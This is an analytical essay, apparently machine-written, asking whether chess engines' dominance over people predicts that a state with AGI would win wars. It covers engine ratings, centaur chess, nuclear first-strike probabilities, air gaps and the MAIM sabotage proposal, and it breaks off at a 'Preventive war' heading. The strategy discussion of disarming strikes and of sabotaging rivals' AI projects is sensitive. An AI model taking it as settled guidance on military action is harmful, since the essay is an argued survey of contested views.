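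The lead has lasted a long time but is not very large. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates engines on games that start with the pieces behind the pawns shuffled, which prevents engines from relying on memorised openings. Reckless was first with 4101 points and Stockfish 18 second with 4093, a difference within the margin of error. Stockfish led by seven points in a list for another kind of shuffled position. The top ten engines in the first list were within 58 points of one another, so the first would be expected to score only about 58% against the tenth. These lists do not cover standard chess, and Banks had not yet tested Stockfish 19, which its developers measured at up to 44 points above version 18.

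IBM's Deep Blue and DeepMind's AlphaZero were each the first chess engine of their kind, and each had a clear lead. Others equalled or passed them within a few years, but neither company tried to stay ahead, and both turned to other problems. The two cases show how quickly others can catch up with a leader who stops, but they are much weaker evidence about a leader who keeps going. Stockfish's developers have kept improving it, and it is still in front after six years, though it was never the first of its kind.

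### Draws and unbalanced openings

Most games between strong engines end in draws if they begin from an even position. AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 drew 72 of their first 100 games and 839 of the 1,000 in the later match. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports a January 2026 test of a new version of Stockfish over 27,000 fast games. Stockfish drew 62% of all the games, some of which were against much weaker engines, and 69% of its 3,000 games against Reckless. It won 670 of the other games against Reckless and lost 256, for a score of 57%. A lead among top engines therefore appears as a modest surplus of wins over many games, and a single game is weak evidence of which engine is better.

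Many players suspect that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If so, two nearly perfect engines starting from the normal position would draw almost every game, and tournament organisers would need a very large number of games to tell which was stronger. Organisers therefore choose the opening moves, and the engines take over in a position where one side, usually White, has a large advantage that may or may not be enough to win. Each engine plays both sides of the same opening, so neither benefits overall. A stronger engine is more likely to win with the better side and draw with the worse one.

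The two games played from each opening count as a pair. In the superfinal of autumn 2020, Stockfish beat Leela 54½–45½. Chess Programming Wiki's *TCEC Season 19* reports that Stockfish won 10 of the 50 pairs and Leela won one. In eight pairs White won both games, so each engine won once and the pair was level. Both games were drawn in the other 31 pairs. Stockfish won 18 games and lost 9 overall, but eight of those wins and eight of those losses cancelled out in the level pairs.

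The share of drawn games in the superfinal has fallen a long way, as these 100-game matches show.

| Superfinal ended | Winner and loser | Score | Drawn games |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Komodo beat Stockfish | 53½–46½ | 89 |
| February 2019 | Stockfish beat Leela | 50½–49½ | 81 |
| February 2021 | Stockfish beat Leela | 53–47 | 78 |
| October 2023 | Stockfish beat Leela | 52–48 | 50 |
| April 2026 | Stockfish beat Reckless | 59–41 | 36 |

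The fall in draws in the last row mostly reflects the organisers' choice of sharper openings. In 2023, half the games had a winner, but Stockfish finished only four points ahead. Draws are still the normal result when two strong engines start from a level position, and wins become common when the chosen opening gives one side an advantage.

### Teams of people and engines

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed a contest in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He called it advanced chess, and other people later called the human-computer teams centaurs. In the first event, in León, Spain, in 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, a grandmaster he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier in fast games without computers. The computers seem to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage by letting both players check their calculations, but ten games between two players are weak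 evidence.

In 2005, a chess website held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two amateurs using three computers won. Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) think the US military can learn from the result. Their paper, *Weak Human, Strong Force*, quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs were better at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into a position. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone, or a strong player with a machine and a worse process. This became known as Kasparov's Law.

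The "law" generalises from one tournament, played when Ponomariov could still beat a top engine without help. It depends on the person being able to spot the engine's mistakes. As engines improve, those mistakes become rarer and harder to recognise, and a person who overrules the engine is more likely to be wrong. At some point even a grandmaster's advice makes the team weaker.

No single tournament shows when engines reached that point. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-highest-rated player, played two games against Stockfish with the help of an older version of Rybka. He drew one and lost the other, although Stockfish had to play without its library of openings and endgame tables. Two games with an outdated engine are weak evidence, but the result is far from what Kasparov's Law would suggest. In January 2020, Lohn (2020) wrote in *What Chess Can Teach Us About the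 Future of AI and War* that "the best chess today is played by computers alone". He treated this as common knowledge and did not say when it became true. The evidence therefore puts the end of the centaur's advantage between 2005 and 2020, probably in the later part of that period.

People still used engines to prepare for their own games. Lohn reports that the 2018 human championship match between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana was the first to open with 12 straight draws, and that every title match since 2005 had produced more draws than wins. Many players blame the engines, which help weaker players defend and find good moves for Black, who moves second. Caruana also used engines to prepare a surprise for the second game, a move that players had almost ignored for centuries. It may have been weaker than the usual choices, but Carlsen assumed that a computer had checked everything that would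 follow. He later avoided a promising attack because he thought Caruana was still playing moves prepared with an engine.

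## Whether the chess analogy carries over to war

The chess analogy has no standard published version. A student paper by Ye (2024), *On War*, comes close. It opens with Deep Blue's victory as the start of an era in which machines increasingly outperform people, then raises the idea that superintelligence could give a state a decisive military advantage. But Ye never says that a war would go the way chess did. The National Interest's *Explained* mentions AlphaZero's defeat of Stockfish in an article that calls the AI race an arms race. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, but that is a contest between people and a machine rather than between two states.

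A reconstruction of the argument goes like this:

1. War, like chess, is a contest that the better decision-maker wins.
2. In chess, machines became better than the best people, and people never caught up.
3. An AGI would be better than the best commanders, as engines are better than grandmasters.
4. A state with AGI would therefore beat a state without it as reliably as an engine beats a grandmaster.

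The chess history is accurate, but war may not be enough like chess for the analogy to hold. The grandmaster in the analogy also plays without an engine, whereas a real rival would probably have AI of its own.

### How military writers have used chess

Military writers have mostly drawn a different lesson from chess, which is that people and machines should work as a team. Lohn writes that Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, used centaur chess, in which people play with the help of computers, to promote the "third offset strategy", a plan to preserve America's military advantage through new technology. Computers would supply speed and prevent blunders, while people focused on the big picture.

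Phillips-Levine and colleagues draw a lesson about training from the 2005 tournament. They think that people who operate military AI must know its limits, or they will trust it too little or too much. Early versions of a system that stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground sometimes took over the controls for no reason, and many pilots switched it off. Some still distrusted it after it had become reliable. Too much trust contributed to the loss of Air France flight 447, whose pilots did not realise that the throttles were near idle after the autopilot disengaged in a storm. Phillips-Levine and colleagues want operators in air combat, who have no time to check, to simply trust a proven system. Intelligence analysts have more time and more ambiguous data, so they need to understand how an AI reached its conclusion.

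This advice depends on people still adding something to the team, which they eventually stopped doing in chess. William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, accept that a person adds nothing to a centaur team that has only 30 to 60 seconds for each move. So they expect fast fighting to drift towards "minotaur" warfare, in which machines direct people, as algorithms direct the staff in Amazon's warehouses. They want people to keep control of strategy, where decisions are slower and involve moral judgement.

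Barry and his co-authors also warn that a side that falls behind in AI-assisted decision-making "may never catch back up", which is close to the claim that the first state with AGI would win. But they expect that between equals who both have AI, each side's sensors would expose the other's attempts to move forces unseen, and neither could easily gain a better position.

Two of their colleagues, Gerras and Hill (2024), go further in doubting human commanders. In *Meat Versus Machines*, the first of three essays, they argue that military planners should assume human intuition has no inherent advantage over AI. Their argument is the best support for the lesson drawn from chess, though they do not mention the game. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they say that experts develop reliable intuition only if their environment is predictable, they can practise repeatedly, and they quickly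 find out whether they were right. War rarely meets any of these conditions. They also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that simple statistical formulas predicted patients' outcomes at least as well as clinicians did.

The second essay, by Hill and Gerras (2024), explains why adding a person to the system might make it worse. If an AI finds targets faster than people can review them, a queue builds up, and the reviewers may start approving targets in batches, accepting whatever the AI recommends, or changing its settings without permission. An Israeli officer who used the targeting system Lavender recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". Although the officer still had formal control, the machine was in effect making the decision.

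In the last essay, Hill and Gerras (2024) write that AI will inevitably surpass human decision-making in war. They still want developers to prove it by testing AI against the best human experts in complex simulated battles, and they accept that the effort could fail after decades of work and hundreds of billions of dollars. Their case against human intuition is stronger than their case for machines, because Meehl's formulas used many past cases with known outcomes and no one has a comparable record of major wars. Hill and Gerras also expect Russia and China to build such systems, so the opponent would probably be another AI.

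Other War College faculty disagree. In the *War Room* podcast episode *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Wilcox and Metcalf draw on many wargames to argue that AI is good at control, such as processing data and speeding up staff work, but cannot master command, which also takes ethical judgement and the ability to inspire people.

The most direct criticism of the analogy is Mind Matters' 2019 essay *Why AI Can’t Win Wars As If Wars Were Chess Games*, which responds to Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. It mainly argues that board games have a finite number of clearly defined positions, which a program can search, while war at the level of strategy has few defined positions and endless ambiguous ones. It makes an exception for narrow tactical problems, such as the best pattern for finding an enemy submarine. Part of this argument is now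 weaker, because today's language models handle loosely defined problems that nobody could have given to a chess engine. The general point still matters, because what an engine does well depends heavily on the conditions of the game.

### Where war differs from chess

Both chess players start with the same 16 pieces, so the result depends almost entirely on skill. States start with different armies, industries and geography, so an engine's record against people cannot show how much skill is needed to make up for a shortage of weapons. AGI might also reduce the shortage by increasing production, as if a player could make new queens during the game. But production takes factories and time, so the outcome would depend on how long the lead lasted as well as on how well the AGI planned.

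Chess players can see the whole board, but armies hide and deceive. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can use either of two mountain passes and the defender can guard only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker will meet the defending army half the time, however clever its planners are. Weisiger's historical example is Germany's invasion of France in 1940. The plan worked, but if the French and British had recognised it sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

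Skill still matters when information is hidden. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players without seeing their cards. But it did so over 10,000 hands, and a state might fight only one major war. AGI could also improve a state's sensors, reducing what an enemy can hide. Hidden information therefore weakens the claim that the AGI state would win *any* war more than the claim that it would usually win.

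Chess has fixed rules and pieces, whereas each side in a war keeps inventing new weapons and defences. Weisiger notes that as drones became more important in Ukraine, both armies invested in jammers and nets to stop them. According to Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable*, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz observed that AlphaZero needed a separately trained version for each game and could not transfer what it had learned. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes the broader point that commercial AI benefits from favourable institutions that may be missing in war.

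Defenders of the analogy have a strong reply, which is that AGI is general by definition, so AlphaZero's narrowness is not evidence that AGI would be limited in the same way. War's lack of fixed rules may even favour the more intelligent side. Anyone can learn to draw at noughts and crosses against a perfect player, because the game is too simple to reward more skill. Chess rewards skill much more, and war might reward it more still, because each side can invent new moves. If so, the chess record understates what AGI could do.

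The main disagreement is about how quickly the returns to intelligence diminish. With some problems, more intelligence barely helps. A brilliant meteorologist can forecast the day after tomorrow much better than an amateur, but has little advantage in forecasting a particular day next year, because tiny unknown differences in current conditions grow too large. Nobody knows how much of a war resembles each kind of forecast. Lohn suggests that a side with worse computers could steer a war into situations with little or no data, where better computers would help least.

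Both chess players know that the goal is checkmate, which ends the game. The Mind Matters essay points out that the sides in a war often do not understand what they were trying to achieve, even afterwards. A chess engine can also sacrifice any piece except the king if that helps it win. OODA Loop's *AI Will Test American Values In The Battlefield* asks what AlphaZero's willingness to give up its pieces would mean for soldiers. A state could include limits on losses in its AGI's instructions, which answers part of the objection. It would be harder to specify a political settlement that a defeated population would accept. Weisiger argues that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government in Iraq and Afghanistan, so a more capable military might not have succeeded.

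The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz gave three reasons why real wars stop short of the extreme: they do not come out of nowhere, they do not consist of a single short blow, and their results are never final. Ye argues that AGI or superintelligence could remove all three restraints, especially after an intelligence explosion, by making attacks almost instantaneous and leaving the loser permanently unable to recover. A chess game is already an isolated contest with a final result, so the analogy would fit better the closer war came to Ye's description.

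Chess players take turns, so one who thinks a thousand times faster still gets only one move at a time. In war, the faster side can act again before the other has responded, which favours the AGI state and is why Hill and Gerras worry about human delays. The advantage is largest in cyber operations and missile defence, where events take seconds. It is smaller when ships have to cross an ocean or factories have to replace lost drones. Weisiger expects a war between equals to destroy weapons so quickly that the rate of resupply would limit what even an AGI could do. He also thinks militaries could get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI.

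**Free practice.** Stockfish's developers have tested it in billions of games, at almost no cost per game. An army cannot fight even ten practice wars against China. It can run simulations, but an AI that learns from a simulation also learns its errors. Lacey is more optimistic in his Small Wars Journal essay, arguing that recorded exercises, tests and thousands of simulations have given the US military excellent data for training AI. Gerras and Hill add that limited practice is a worse problem for human commanders, because a bad decision can kill them, while an AI can survive its mistakes and learn from them.

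That is a fair reply on whether AI would learn faster than generals, but it doesn't remove the risk in the first war. Weisiger expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find. Its owner might be unable to tell a blind spot from a brilliant idea. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, ask whether a commander would risk thousands of lives on a strategy that looked certain to fail by every standard of their training. Chess players can test an engine's strange move in a practice game, but commanders may have to decide without that kind of evidence.

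The most serious problem with the chess analogy is that a nuclear power losing a war can destroy both sides, which a losing chess player cannot do. A state with AGI could therefore outplay its rival at every stage and still lose its cities. Proponents reply that AGI would disable the rival's weapons first, but chess provides no evidence about whether it could.

### Skill against material

Chess does provide some evidence about how far extra forces can make up for less skill. Stronger players often give weaker ones a handicap, known as odds, by removing some of their own pieces. An amateur with an estimated rating of 1100 played Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, with the engine giving odds. By the Elo formula, he had about one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game. The table uses the conventional piece values, in which a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

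| Stockfish played without | Amateur's points against Stockfish's | Amateur's results |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 39 against 30 | Won 9 of 10 games |
| Two bishops | 39 against 33 | Won 2 of 4 |
| A rook | 39 against 34 | One win and one draw in about 50 |
| A knight | 39 against 36 | Lost all of a few games |

With an extra queen, he tried to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. He started with 30% more material. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 50% more (27 points against 18), and Stockfish would have fewer pieces with which to set traps. An extra rook was much less useful than its value suggests because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference. Extra forces in a war may have the same problem if they are far from the fighting when it starts.

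These were a few dozen games by one amateur, and they probably understate what a superior player can do. Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so it does not look for moves that would confuse a weak player. It also gets little or no training in games that it starts without a queen. Developers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero for handicap games. These avoid exchanges, keep the position complicated and do far better than ordinary engines. The queen-odds version regularly beats club players online, and the knight-odds version has beaten grandmasters in fast games. By comparison, one grandmaster with an extra knight had scored about 80% against Komodo, an ordinary engine. Most of the games against the special versions are short and informal, and people should do better with more time to think. Even so, the amateur's nine wins out of ten are not a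 reliable guide to how he would do against an opponent trained for the handicap.

Handicaps also matter more between strong players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped to develop Komodo, was rated about 2400 and estimated that he would break even against a player rated 1800 if he started without a knight. That made the knight worth about 600 rating points. He put its value at about 1,000 points when the player receiving the advantage was around master strength, and at perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds. Strong players are better at using an extra piece and less likely to lose it through their own mistakes.

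Military theorists have their own formula for numbers and quality. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War that, when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength is:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force outnumbered three to one would need units nine times as effective to be equal. If AGI made each unit twice as effective, that would offset a numerical disadvantage of only about 1.4 to one. Real battles fit the law poorly, and AGI might help in ways it leaves out, such as choosing where to fight. But the law gives a reason to doubt that better decisions alone would defeat a much larger force, unless they were far better.

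### A rival without AI and a rival with older AI

The analogy works best when the AGI state fights an opponent without AI, as when a chess engine plays an unaided person. The AGI state would make faster and better decisions. Weisiger agrees that the gap between militaries that use AI well and those that do not would keep growing. The AGI state would probably win most conventional battles unless it was badly outnumbered, but it might still fail to control the country afterwards.

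But the states that most worry proponents already have AI. People who follow China's best models estimate that they are months behind America's. The leading state could also lose access to its AI during a war. Lohn imagines an enemy jamming the links between American forces and their supercomputers, leaving those forces to face the enemy's computers without their own. He expects people in that position to become either very cautious or deliberately unpredictable.

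Against a rival with slightly older AI, the better comparison is one engine playing another. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than the previous version, which predicts a score of about 56%. A 150-point improvement, which took Stockfish's developers about two years, predicts a score of about 70%. When games start from even positions, much of the score comes from draws. A government would need much better odds than these to risk a war with a great power.

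Small differences in material also matter more when the players are close in skill. Since 2022, Stockfish's developers have scaled its evaluation so that a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. If war is similar, a rival with slightly worse AI but more missiles or ships might have the better chance of winning. Lohn expects AI to have an equalising effect because companies and universities drive its progress and share their results more widely than militaries do. Weisiger thinks AGI would still bring gains against an advanced military, but smaller ones than against a military that had not adopted AI.

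Proponents can reply that this comparison assumes a small gap. If an intelligence explosion turned a lead of a few months into an enormous difference in ability, the better comparison would be today's Stockfish against Deep Blue. Such a gap could make the analogy work even against a rival with AI. But we can't learn from chess whether one that large would open. The closest precedent in chess was AlphaZero's sudden rise, and its lead appears to have been brief.

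## Nuclear deterrence and what rivals would do

According to the theory of deterrence, a state with AGI that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy the rival's weapons before they were fired, stop the order to fire from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It would have to succeed at the first attempt, because a rival that survived would have every reason to use its remaining weapons. Chess provides no evidence about whether a state with AGI could do this.

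### What a disarming attack has to achieve

The largest nuclear powers keep their weapons on several kinds of launcher, and each is hard to destroy for a different reason. Missile silos don't move, so an attacker knows where they are but has to hit them before the rival launches the missiles inside. Mobile launchers can drive away, so the attacker has to find them and strike before they move again. Submarines are the hardest targets because they can hide in the ocean for weeks or months. The attacker has to strike all these weapons at the same time because the first explosions would warn the crews of the rest.

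Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. Then:

average number of survivors = 200 × (1 − 0.99) = 2

P(no survivors) = 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attack with a 99% chance of destroying each warhead would still leave the rival with at least one warhead 87% of the time. To have a 99% chance of leaving none, the attacker would have to fail against no more than about one warhead in 20,000.

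No single method has to be that good, because missile defence can stop some of the warheads that survive a strike. If the strike destroys 95% of the warheads and the defence stops 80% of the rest, each warhead has a 1% chance of getting through (0.05 × 0.20), the same as in the first row of the table. To match the second row, the defence would have to stop 98% of the rest. But if the rival doubled its arsenal to 400 warheads, an attack that was 99.9% effective against each one would stop them all only 67% of the time.

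These figures assume that what happens to one warhead doesn't affect what happens to another. In a real attack the outcomes would be linked, in ways that could help either side. If, for example, a software error had a 10% chance of ruining the whole operation, an attack otherwise 99.9% effective against each warhead would succeed completely about 74% of the time. No improvement against individual warheads could raise that above 90%.

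A breakthrough that worked against every warhead at once would help the attacker. If a single method had a 99% chance of destroying the entire arsenal and otherwise did nothing, the average number of surviving warheads would still be two, but the chance that none survived would be 99% instead of 13%. Putting several warheads on one submarine has a similar but smaller effect. If the rival's 200 warheads were spread evenly across ten submarines, and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each one, it would sink them all about 90% of the time. If it missed any, at least 20 warheads would survive.

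So AGI might give a state a decisive advantage through one method that worked against a whole class of weapons, provided that the attacker had good reason to trust it. AGI would not then have to make thousands of separate operations nearly perfect.

### Why deterrence might survive AGI

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that any state could have that kind of confidence. He explains why in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence, so his argument also addresses the strongest form of the claim.

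The "nuclear revolution" of his title is the change nuclear weapons made to the relationship between military strength and security. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon says the most important change was that a state could destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a small country facing a determined great power needed a powerful ally. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even with a far larger arsenal, the United States has not been able to overthrow the North Korean government or stop its weapons programme. Fearon concludes that a state made vastly richer by AGI, with swarms of excellent drones, would face the same problem.

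To escape it, the state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks a strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, carried out by sensors, missiles and people that had never done the job together. A realistic rehearsal would be impossible, so even a superintelligence would have to rely on simulations full of assumptions, and small errors could greatly change the odds. If an AI estimated a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead when the true figure was 99%, the chance of destroying them all would be 13%, not 82%, and the state might discover the error only during the attack.

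A state could test parts of the plan, for example by tracking its own submarines or intercepting its own missiles. These tests would reduce the uncertainty but would not show how the rival's equipment and crews would behave under a surprise attack.

Some information may also be unavailable to an attacker, however intelligent. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing coins in private. An AGI could not know the result before the general issued the order. A submarine crew could choose its patrol route in the same way. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining data from huge numbers of sensors may be computationally intractable, and that an adversary could make it harder by adding decoys.

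Fearon also argues that a rival would have many ways to respond, even without AGI of its own. It could hide weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory. If sensors could detect submarines throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

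Weisiger reaches a similar conclusion. He finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single one that gets through could do intolerable damage. This argument depends on what leaders would choose, so it would be weaker for a government that believed it was about to be attacked.

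The countermeasures are less reassuring if AGI produces a new capability very quickly, because moving submarines into lakes or putting weapons on the seabed takes time, and a rival might not know that its existing forces had become vulnerable. Fearon accepts that how fast a rival responded would depend on politics and organisation. Some of his countermeasures would also be dangerous. A government that hid nuclear devices in foreign cities, for example, would risk losing control of them or being caught.

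He has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash the people who run a nuclear arsenal, and says that in such a world nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems. He complains that nobody can discuss policy sensibly if proponents may credit AGI with any power that physics allows. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

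That is a good reason not to rule out a method nobody has thought of, but a much weaker reason to expect one. It also doesn't help a government decide whether to attack, because the government would need to know that the method worked.

### How AI could expose or disable the weapons

The most concrete worry is that AI could make submarines easier to detect. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of advances. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, the science of detecting submarines would already be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

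Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a prediction, so it is not evidence that sensing will improve that fast. It does show a real weakness in relying on countermeasures, because navies design submarines to last for decades. But even with better science, a state would have to build the sensors and put them in the sea before it could find any submarines. Faster research could also help a rival make its submarines quieter, if it had similar AI. The example is about American submarines, so the United States could be the one that loses its deterrent.

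Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang also take the possibility seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their list of what superintelligence might produce largely matches Aschenbrenner's: a "transparent ocean", a way to find mobile launchers, and effective missile defence. Any of these could be a common breakthrough that makes the independent calculation misleading. An attacker would still have to combine them, because a transparent ocean would not help find launchers on land.

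A cyber attack on command systems might be quicker and could affect every kind of launcher at once. Fearon replies that cutting communications would disable the weapons only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. States could protect themselves by air-gapping their systems (isolating them from outside networks) and using printed tables of random codes.

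Weisiger says that an AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, did get into computers that were cut off from the internet, but that does not show that attackers could disable hundreds of weapons at a chosen moment. Weisiger also points out that cyber attacks have not disabled Ukraine, although Russia has had every reason to use its best tools there.

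A government that feared losing its command system might automate its retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think the idea might appeal to weaker states that were losing ground. Automation would make a cyber attack on commanders less useful, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

Fearon is even more sceptical about perfect missile defence than about a disarming strike, because hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, cheap decoys can overwhelm the defences, and an enemy can deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. He mentions that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Proponents might reply that AGI would detect any attempt to smuggle in a bomb, but he seems to doubt it.

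An AI advantage too small to win a nuclear war could still make one more likely. Fearon thinks a planned attack would remain unlikely if AI made a first strike more likely to succeed but not certain to. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the mere impression that a rival can locate nuclear weapons might lead states to keep their forces closer to hair-trigger alert.

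### What an AGI power could win without disarming its rival

A nuclear rival might not use its weapons over every loss. Fearon compares conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's leader, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

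AGI would be most useful where the other side has less at stake. Fearon suggests that China could use AGI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The United States would then have to decide how much nuclear risk to accept for a territory that is not its own. An AGI power might win a conflict like that without disabling its rival's nuclear weapons.

Fearon expects AGI to favour defenders once more than one state has it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they would face better-aimed fire. He also thinks AI-driven hacking might make all sides more cautious, since a commander whose systems might be compromised would be less sure that a complicated operation would work. These are his guesses, and he allows that an AGI able to disable an enemy's systems while protecting its own could greatly strengthen an attack, at least in the short run.

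Winning battles might not get a state what it wants. Weisiger points out that nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with non-nuclear states. He infers that even a state with a reliable nuclear monopoly, which the United States had for a few years after 1945, might not get its way in everyday disputes. He also does not think AGI could make up the difference with propaganda, because even a perfectly worded message would not persuade people to act against their core interests. If people came to suspect that any message favourable to the AGI power came from a machine, they might resist it more strongly.

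This objection is strongest when the winner wants a friendly government that can survive without it, as the United States did in Iraq and Afghanistan. A state content to rule by force might need much less consent, especially if AI could do most of the surveillance and policing. Rendall and colleagues think it reasonable to fear that superintelligence would give governments enormous powers of coercion and manipulation. Past occupations are therefore only a rough guide to what an AGI power could impose, though they are good evidence that defeating an army and governing a country are separate tasks.

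### Sabotage before the lead matures

Rivals could act before the leader is able to disarm them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a great power would try to sabotage any AI project that threatened to bring it under a rival's control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

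Rivals would have a reason to intervene even if the project went badly. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a short summary of the proposal, a state that built superintelligence would either keep control of it, and could then threaten its rivals, or lose control and endanger everyone. If the leading state knows that rivals have reason to intervene in both cases, the threat alone might stop it from trying. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the idea as a way of redirecting an impulse that states would have anyway. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* applies it to the leaders of China and Russia, who "would not stand idly by" as an American monopoly on power approached.

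If this is right, it undermines the second step of the argument for decisive advantage, because rivals could shorten the leader's lead without improving their own AI. Data centres are large and fixed, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage or a missile attack could halt work at one almost immediately. A well-resourced state might also steal the leader's model, as Aschenbrenner feared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only level five can withstand a determined effort by a powerful state.

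Defending against all this would be expensive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, lists possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, power supplies and the researchers themselves. Protecting only some of them may achieve little, since an attacker can choose the weakest. The precautions could also slow the leader's research and reduce the lead they are meant to protect. Mueller's alternatives are to threaten retaliation or to offer rivals something, such as transparency or shared technology, in return for restraint.

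Rivals might also decide not to interfere. Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it needed and try to use the technology better than they did. Sabotage would then be counterproductive. This strategy makes sense only if China expects time to catch up, so a Chinese government that believed in a sudden intelligence explosion would be less likely to choose it.

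### Whether rivals would carry out the threat

A threat of sabotage deters only if the leader thinks the rival is able and willing to act on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in MAIM as a temporary measure but doubt it would be stable. They note that severe, precisely targeted cyber attacks have been rare even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. A major AI project could also use its own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. If that made hacking and covert sabotage impractical, the rival would have to threaten missile strikes on a nuclear power's data centres.

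That threat is hard to believe, because the owner of the data centres could retaliate. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. Training an AI produces nothing as visible to the public as a missile launcher, and many officials might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

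The leader also has to understand why its rival is alarmed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A government that regards AI as an ordinary commercial technology may not expect anyone to risk war over it. Even a rival that takes the threat of AGI seriously would need to know how close the leader was to building it. An attack on the wrong data centre, or at the wrong time, could start a war without stopping the project. And as algorithms and chips improve, developers may no longer need huge data centres, which would leave the rival without an obvious target.

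Covert sabotage avoids part of the credibility problem, because a state can carry it out without first making a threat. Mueller notes that the victim may not know whom to blame, which makes retaliation harder and sabotage more tempting. But secrecy also weakens the warning to other states. Sabotage could therefore delay the state leading the AGI race quite often, even if MAIM never became a stable system of deterrence.

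The historical examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give can support either side. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured preventive action against the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, and American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. These cases show that serious people contemplate such attacks, but in both the United States held back and its rival got the bomb. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

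### Preventive war

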